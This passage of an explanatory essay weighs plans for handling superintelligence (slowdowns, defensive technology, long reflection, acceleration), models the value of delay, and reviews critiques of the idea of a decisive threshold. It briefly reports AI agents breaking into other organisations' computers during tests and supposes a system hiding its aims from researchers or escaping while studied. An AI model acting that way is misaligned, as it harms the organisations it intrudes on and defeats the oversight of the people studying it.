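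The planners acknowledge that their plan is risky. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of them, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Kokotajlo gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening and, if it does, about a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe. The plan may also come too late. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, which would fit a deal struck in the late 2020s, but his group has since moved its forecast to an earlier date, 2027.

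### Put the defences first

Both courses depend on an agreement between rival governments. Another approach is to change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people. He argued that even if nobody can stop a technology for good, people may influence whether it comes before or after a defence against it.

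Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a similar idea in a 2023 essay and called it "d/acc", with the "d" standing mainly for "defensive". He wanted faster work on vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software, and tools that help people judge what they read online. He preferred defences that don't require a powerful central authority, since such an authority could itself become the danger. In 2025 he also proposed equipment that could, in an emergency, cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

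Suppose AI progress will make a new weapon possible in four years and a defence against it in six, leaving people exposed for two years. If all AI progress ran at half speed, the weapon would arrive in eight years and the defence in twelve, so people would be exposed for four. If only the defence were developed twice as fast, it would arrive in three years, a year before the weapon. Slowing all AI progress would help only if people used the extra time for work that doesn't depend on AI.

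The best argument for this approach is that people can start without waiting for a treaty. A city can improve the air in its schools even if no other city does, and it will benefit even if superintelligence never comes.

However, it isn't always clear which technologies are defensive. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which brought more money into the race. Scher and colleagues raise the more basic problem that superintelligence could invent whole classes of weapons, and defence would fail if people couldn't counter even one of them. Better defences against viruses and hackers would make a takeover harder, but they probably wouldn't stop a system far more capable than the people who built those defences.

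### Keep the options open, then reflect

Ord's long reflection, which MacAskill has also advocated, is a plan for after the danger has passed. People would put off anything they couldn't undo, such as locking in their values or settling the galaxy, until they had worked out which future would be best.

MacAskill argues that the time people spend on a decision should be proportionate to its importance. People take a few minutes to plan an evening and may take months to choose a career, so a decision that could shape civilisation for millions of years might deserve centuries of thought. Waiting would also give people time to notice moral mistakes before making them permanent.

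The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that nobody could hold the whole world back for a period of reflection without something like a world government, which might never give up its power. Suppose five powers could each start an irreversible change, such as seizing resources in space, and each had a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all five would wait for a century would be less than 1%. The reflection would therefore need strong enforcement, which could itself become a form of lock-in.

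It is also unclear who would take part. Most people would have no reason to accept conclusions reached only by philosophers, but if everyone took part, each country might want to protect its own religion or political system from the debate. An AI adviser clever enough to improve everyone's arguments could also steer the conclusions, as could the owner of the most popular adviser. If the reflection lasted for centuries, others would have set the rules before most of the participants were born.

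MacAskill's viatopia proposal requires less than a worldwide pause for thought, since people could go on living and experimenting as long as nobody closed off everyone else's options. Plan A would have people decide within about a decade which values AI should have, which leaves even less time for thought. Alexander expects that countries, companies or individuals might simply give their systems different values and let the systems bargain.

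These weaknesses apply more to the ideal than to the first step towards it. A government could refuse to make a space treaty permanent, or require a law on AI rights to expire after ten years, without planning for centuries of debate.

### Go as fast as possible

Waiting could also do harm. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent most of them. Kurzweil expects that, from around 2030, medicine will add at least a year to the remaining life expectancy of the best-informed people for every year that passes. On that view, even a short delay could deprive some people of a very long life.

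The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them was a form of murder. "Effective accelerationists", who formed an online movement in 2022, also want faster progress. They tend to trust competition between many companies more than any authority strong enough to restrain those companies.

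This course is the easiest to pursue, because companies and states are already racing. Its main weakness is that the lives lost to delay have to be weighed against the lives at risk from haste. The case is also weaker if less dangerous AI could provide the cures. Many signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want more AI for medicine, and Alexander expects Plan A to bring a cure for cancer by 2035. He remarks that even the planners' slow scenario would move much faster than the fast one accelerationists imagine.

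### What is a year of delay worth?

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that anyone who gives every possible future life equal weight should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of settling space quickly. He calculated that if each star in our region of the universe could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling it would lose about a hundred trillion potential lives. But the stars will last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny share of the possible lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

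In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers how living standards affect the decision to keep using AI. In his simplest example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and society chooses when to switch it off for good. The gain from another year of AI is worth a tenth of a year's consumption, valued at current living standards, while the expected loss is a hundredth of the value of people's lives. Society should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts from a value of about six times, so society would use AI at first.

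How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the value of a year of life reaches ten only once people are about 55 times richer. Society would then run the AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of about 33%. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the one before, society would stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a risk of about 4%. In this second case, even infinite wealth would raise wellbeing by only a sixth, so it would justify a one-off risk of at most about 14%.

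Bostrom notes Jones's finding that people should tolerate a much larger total risk if AI also reduces mortality. A further healthy decade may be worth nearly as much as the one before, while a tenth car adds little to a rich person's life.

Bostrom's 2026 paper concentrates on this benefit and counts only people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. People have about 40 years left on average. If nobody aged, and everyone kept the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. A chance of success of 1 − x would then be worth more than doing without superintelligence if

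(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These figures compare launching now with never launching, which few people propose. A simpler calculation shows the effect of waiting one more year. About 0.75% of living people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, 0.75% of the people now alive would die because of a year's delay, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 1% of them on average. The delay is worthwhile for people now alive only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.75 points.

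This approximation works for low risks. If the risk were 20%, the year's delay would have to cut it by only about 0.6 percentage points, since a fifth of the people who lived to see the launch would die in the catastrophe anyway.

The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions, counting every life equally.

| Assumptions | Cut in extinction risk that makes a year's delay worthwhile |
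|---|---|
| Superintelligence prevents all deaths; only people now alive count | 0.75 points |
| It prevents one death in five; only people now alive count | 0.15 points |
| It prevents all deaths; future people also count, and there will be five times as many as are alive now | 0.13 points |
| The same, but there will be 100 times as many | 0.007 points |

The future can matter without being astronomically long. If the population stayed the same and people lived for about 80 years, about five times today's population would live in the next four centuries. Four centuries is also civilisation's expected remaining lifespan in Thorstad's example of a 20% risk per century.

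Doubts about medicine make it easier to justify delaying superintelligence only if they are doubts about how many people it would save. Suppose its cures would take ten years to test and distribute. A year's delay would still make them arrive a year later, so it would cause about as many extra deaths as if the cures could be used immediately. But if ordinary AI would provide the same cures during the delay, waiting would cause far fewer extra deaths.

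Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers. Ord estimates that risks other than AI total about 7% a century, or 0.07 percentage points a year. If superintelligence would remove them all, someone who counts 100 times today's population should accept a year's delay only if it cuts the risk from AI by nearly 0.08 percentage points, about ten times the figure in the table.

Bostrom's timing model makes short delays look more harmful than this calculation does. He assumes that one person in 40 (2.5%) dies each year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. But many people alive today are young, so the actual share is now less than a third of that and will rise as they age. The assumption is more reasonable for a delay of several decades than for one of a year or two.

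### Whose risk, and when?

Young people have more reason than old people to accept a delay. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so a one-year delay would be worthwhile for them if it cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. An 80-year-old's chance of dying is about 5%, so the delay would have to cut the risk by about five points. Bostrom adds that poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight would generally favour going faster. But old people may care more about their grandchildren than about living to see the cures.

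Someone who thinks only of their own lifetime may accept a risk that would be terrible for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. With a better technique, a selfish developer could decide to launch a system that it would otherwise have held back.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends as much on the initial risk as on whose lives count. At least 7% of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. If the risk from AI is 3%, the median for AI experts in the 2022 tournament, even eliminating it wouldn't make up for those deaths. But it would cut the risk by 0.3 points a year, which is enough to justify the delay for someone who counts 100 times today's population. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a much larger benefit, putting the chance of a great future at 20% with no slowdown,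 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown and 95% with a well-executed Plan A. If those numbers are even roughly right, the delay is worthwhile for people now alive as well. But they are one person's judgement of a plan that person helped to write, and 95% looks high beside Kokotajlo's 15% chance of catastrophe.

The value of a year's delay also depends on when it happens. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built the system they fear, because they can then study it directly and use it in their research. He expects the easy problems to run out after a year or so. In many of his scenarios it is best to build the system quickly and then wait, usually for months or a few years, before putting it to full use. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this because it means building the dangerous system first, and such a system might hide its aims from researchers or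 escape while they studied it.

Bostrom also lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people less willing to stop later, or it might exempt the armed forces and so move AI development into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving while governments held back the most capable models, progress could jump when the pause ended. For these reasons, he says his results don't by themselves recommend any policy.

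In another version of his model, the developers don't know how dangerous the system is, but they can test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, with no date fixed in advance. This policy helps only if whoever controls the system is willing and able to wait after a bad result.

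## Does the idea of one decisive threshold mislead?

Every plan to ban, slow or speed up superintelligence is based on the assumption that a decisive period is coming. Some critics think this assumption is wrong.

### Machines change quickly, societies slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the best-developed alternative. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

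Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several stages of technological change. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws or different ways of organising a company. Invention can speed up sharply while diffusion barely speeds up.

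Early electric factories show why the last stage takes so long. O'Reilly recounts in *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?* that factories gained little from electricity until their owners stopped relying on one big central power plant and gave each small machine its own supply.

Safety concerns also slow diffusion. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test the next tool slowly.

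If AI follows this pattern, people will have many chances to change course. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They add that many limits on a system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

Events in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the view that AI's effects must wait for slow adoption. During their developers' tests, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, so the harm came before any release. AI research is also unusual because developers can use their own models to do it. Anthropic can use Claude to build the next Claude without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers don't have to wait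 for slow adoption either.

One can therefore accept their view of the economy without accepting their view of the danger, as the journalist Derek Thompson roughly does. He calls the original essay one of the wisest pieces of writing about AI he has seen and agrees that jobs will change slowly, but he is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Narayanan is a leading critic of the threshold idea, but he has identified a point where control could fail, which is close to a threshold. In September 2026, responding to Anthropic's figures on automated research, he predicted that AI could do every well-specified task without causing a sudden jump, because people would still do the work between those tasks, work that nobody can specify. He pointed to software teams that let AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He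 thinks this human bottleneck helps people stay in control. But he wrote that "full RSI", a closed loop of recursive self-improvement, could upset that balance, and that it is arguably a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence.

How near such a loop is depends partly on how AI learns. In the Asterisk debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which takes time. Ajeya Cotra asks what would happen if skills from fields with plentiful data carried over to fields without it. If they did, much of that delay would disappear.

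The threshold claim also doesn't need a single moment. The First World War followed a German promise of support, an Austrian ultimatum and a Russian mobilisation in July 1914, each of which left the next government less room to turn back. Historians still argue about when war became unavoidable, but few would deny that those weeks were decisive. Decisions about AI spread over five or ten years could together be decisive in the same way. If they were spread over fifty years, with time to correct each mistake, the threshold claim would be wrong.

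The economist Noah Smith doubts that the speed of the explosion matters much. Naam argues in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In his introduction to the essay, Smith says that the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without an explosion in 2027. If Smith is right, society has longer to prepare than the fastest forecasts suggest but may have to make much the same choices.

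### Has the singularity already begun?

On 23 February 2025 Elon Musk wrote, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing can return from beyond a black hole's event horizon, so taken literally, Altman meant that nobody could now stop the singularity. He still thought people could influence the outcome, since he recommended solving alignment and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

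Someone falling into a large black hole would notice nothing special at the event horizon, whose position depends partly on what falls in later. If the singularity has a horizon like that, nobody could know at the time that they had reached it, including Musk and Altman, who said they had.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). No single event would show that AGI had arrived, as the first atomic explosion showed that the bomb worked. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while other people saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect, because its effects depend on what society does with it.

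In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) rejects Musk's and Altman's declarations. He says that crossing the threshold would take a system that keeps improving itself with nothing but computing power, electricity and data, and that nobody has demonstrated one.

Klainerman accepts that some programs already improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code and tests the changes, some of which make it better at finding further changes. But its designers chose the goals and the tests. He compares this with seventy years of attempts to make a living cell from simple chemicals. Researchers have produced many of the parts but have not got them to sustain one another.

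Klainerman also doubts that an optimising machine can invent new concepts, and asks what score it could have maximised to discover calculus or evolution. His best example is from algebra, where Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions, which transformed algebra. Klainerman welcomes machines that find proofs, but sees no evidence that they can invent concepts as Galois did.

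Mathematics has advanced since Klainerman wrote in October. In late November, *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Claude had then cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Klainerman could fairly answer that a shorter proof may still contain no new idea. His most important goal in his own field is to replace a proof of over 2,000 pages with one that is shorter and more conceptual.

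But an intelligence explosion may not need a genius like Galois. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already excels at, where persistence yields many easy gains. A technological singularity doesn't require full autonomy either. If METR is right, Anthropic has doubled its pace with people still involved in every cycle, and enough further doublings would leave governments unable to keep up even if AI never worked alone.

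Klainerman's case therefore gives good reason to reject the claim that the singularity has begun, but weaker reason to think it won't begin. The point of no return is hard to recognise, which is a reason to prepare early. Suppose the chance to act will close at some unknown time in the next ten years, with every moment equally likely, and a safeguard takes three years to build. Starting today gives a 70% chance of finishing in time, while waiting two years for clearer signs gives 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement will happen, but they think it could and want early warning systems for it.

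### Whose idea is it?

The philosopher Émile P. Torres objects mainly to what supporters of the singularity want. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the term "TESCREAL" for a group of related movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres says these movements look forward to a future in which digital beings take over from humanity.

*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) cites a 5 October post in which Musk described spreading superintelligence to the stars as "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that humanity's role was to start superintelligence and then hand over to it.

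Torres makes a similar charge against people who fear AI. Scott Alexander wrote in his letter to Pinker that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn civilisation to permanent childhood or an early grave. Torres replies that this treats a future without superintelligence as an existential catastrophe, even though hardly any of the world's 8.3 billion people want AI to take over. Torres also asks whether trying to hand those people over to AI would end in war.

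This criticism is partly about the argument itself, because what counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what humanity's potential is. Ten thousand peaceful years on Earth could be a catastrophe to someone who thinks that potential includes a galaxy full of digital minds, but would be a success to someone who doesn't. The threshold claim should not depend on that dispute, and it doesn't have to, because extinction and permanent tyranny are disasters on either view.

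People can also fear superintelligence without holding the ideology. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry both signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and neither is known for holding it. thezvi, who has long warned about superintelligence, opposes giving the future to AI and reports that many others have recently said the same.

Other critics compare the singularity with religious prophecy. Both have a day of reckoning, a promise of eternal life and an all-powerful being. Fisher and Severini list several writers who make the comparison, mostly about Kurzweil, and mention a possible historical link to the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Kurzweil has not always discouraged the comparison. He answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

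The resemblance is a good reason to check whether believers would accept any evidence against them, but it can't show that they are wrong. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists thought this sounded too much like Genesis. Astronomers settled the matter decades later by finding radiation left over from the early universe.

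People can find a motive behind almost every position in this debate, but even if they are right about the motives, that doesn't show whether AI will improve itself. Marc Andreessen has called people who fear AI naive ideologues or self-interested opportunists. Klainerman suggests that some academics are alarmed because automation now threatens their own jobs, after they spent years explaining why other people had to adapt. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

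Motives matter when listeners have only someone's word to go on. Suppose the head of an AI company would announce a takeoff with 90% probability if one had started and, because the announcement attracts investors, with 60% probability if it hadn't. The announcement should then raise a listener's estimate that a takeoff has started from 10% to only about 14%. Published data don't lose their value in this way if outsiders can check them.

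In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) argues against dismissing the belief in imminent superintelligence as the ramblings of charlatans, since many well-informed people take it seriously. He also notes that the belief combines claims about direction with claims about speed and scale. A sceptic can accept that AI will do more and more of its own research and still doubt that the world will change completely soon afterwards.

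### When a warning does damage

Warning people about a decisive threshold can make them behave badly, even if the warning is true. Someone who believes that one project will decide the future has a reason to finish first, as Fisher and Severini point out, and may also want to hide the work and set aside ordinary rules.

A 2015 email that later came out in a lawsuit provides some direct evidence of racing. Altman told Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that December. The email can't show how much slower progress would have been without racing, and money would have drawn companies into AI even without any talk of a singularity.

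A clearer false alarm came in the late 1950s, during the Cold War, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" that would soon leave the Soviet Union dominant. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had at most about 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to avoid helping others go faster, which is a reason a believer in the threshold would give. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons, and companies kept secrets long before anyone worried about superintelligence.

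Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence about emergency powers from older technologies. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later removed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. However, the surveillance that grew in response to dynamite terrorism lasted longer. These cases show that fear of a technology can expand state power, but not how much a belief in a singularity would add.

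Talk of a distant catastrophe might also distract people from present harms, such as wrongful arrests after facial-recognition software misidentifies someone. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people and published the results in 2025. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence that such talk doesn't distract the public, but weaker evidence about legislators and charities, whose time and money are limited.

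The losses from a false alarm have to be weighed against the losses from ignoring a real threshold. Suppose that passing a real threshold unprepared would mean a loss of 100 units, and that emergency measures would mean a loss of 5 whether or not the threshold is real. If the measures would prevent the whole loss of 100, they are worthwhile when the chance of a real threshold is above 5%, but if they would prevent only a tenth of it, the chance must be above 50%.

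Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the threshold is real, but they also think restrictions on AI models would achieve little, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. They would rather build resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and pay people to report software flaws without deciding who is right about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that controls on AI would keep growing as new technologies appeared, in which case their cost would be much more than 5.

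Resilience works well against disasters that leave people able to make repairs, but it does little against extinction or a takeover by AI systems that would prevent the repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that if their view of AI is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Even someone who finds them mostly convincing therefore has a strong reason to pair resilience with close monitoring of automated AI research.

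Each objection leaves part of the threshold claim untouched:

| Objection | Premises it attacks | Premises it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI will spread over decades, and people can keep control of it | Acceleration and timing; divergence, as far as it depends on AI takeover; permanence, because slow change leaves time for corrections | Choice, which the objection relies on |
| Nobody can recognise the point of no return | Choice, but only if people must see the point before they can act | Acceleration, divergence, permanence and timing |
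| AI can't sustain its own improvement or invent new concepts | Acceleration, and therefore timing | Divergence, permanence and choice |
| The idea serves an ideology or resembles a religion | None directly, though it disputes which outcomes count as failures under divergence | All five, if failure means extinction or tyranny |
| The idea encourages racing, secrecy and emergency powers | None directly, though racing would make choice harder | All five |
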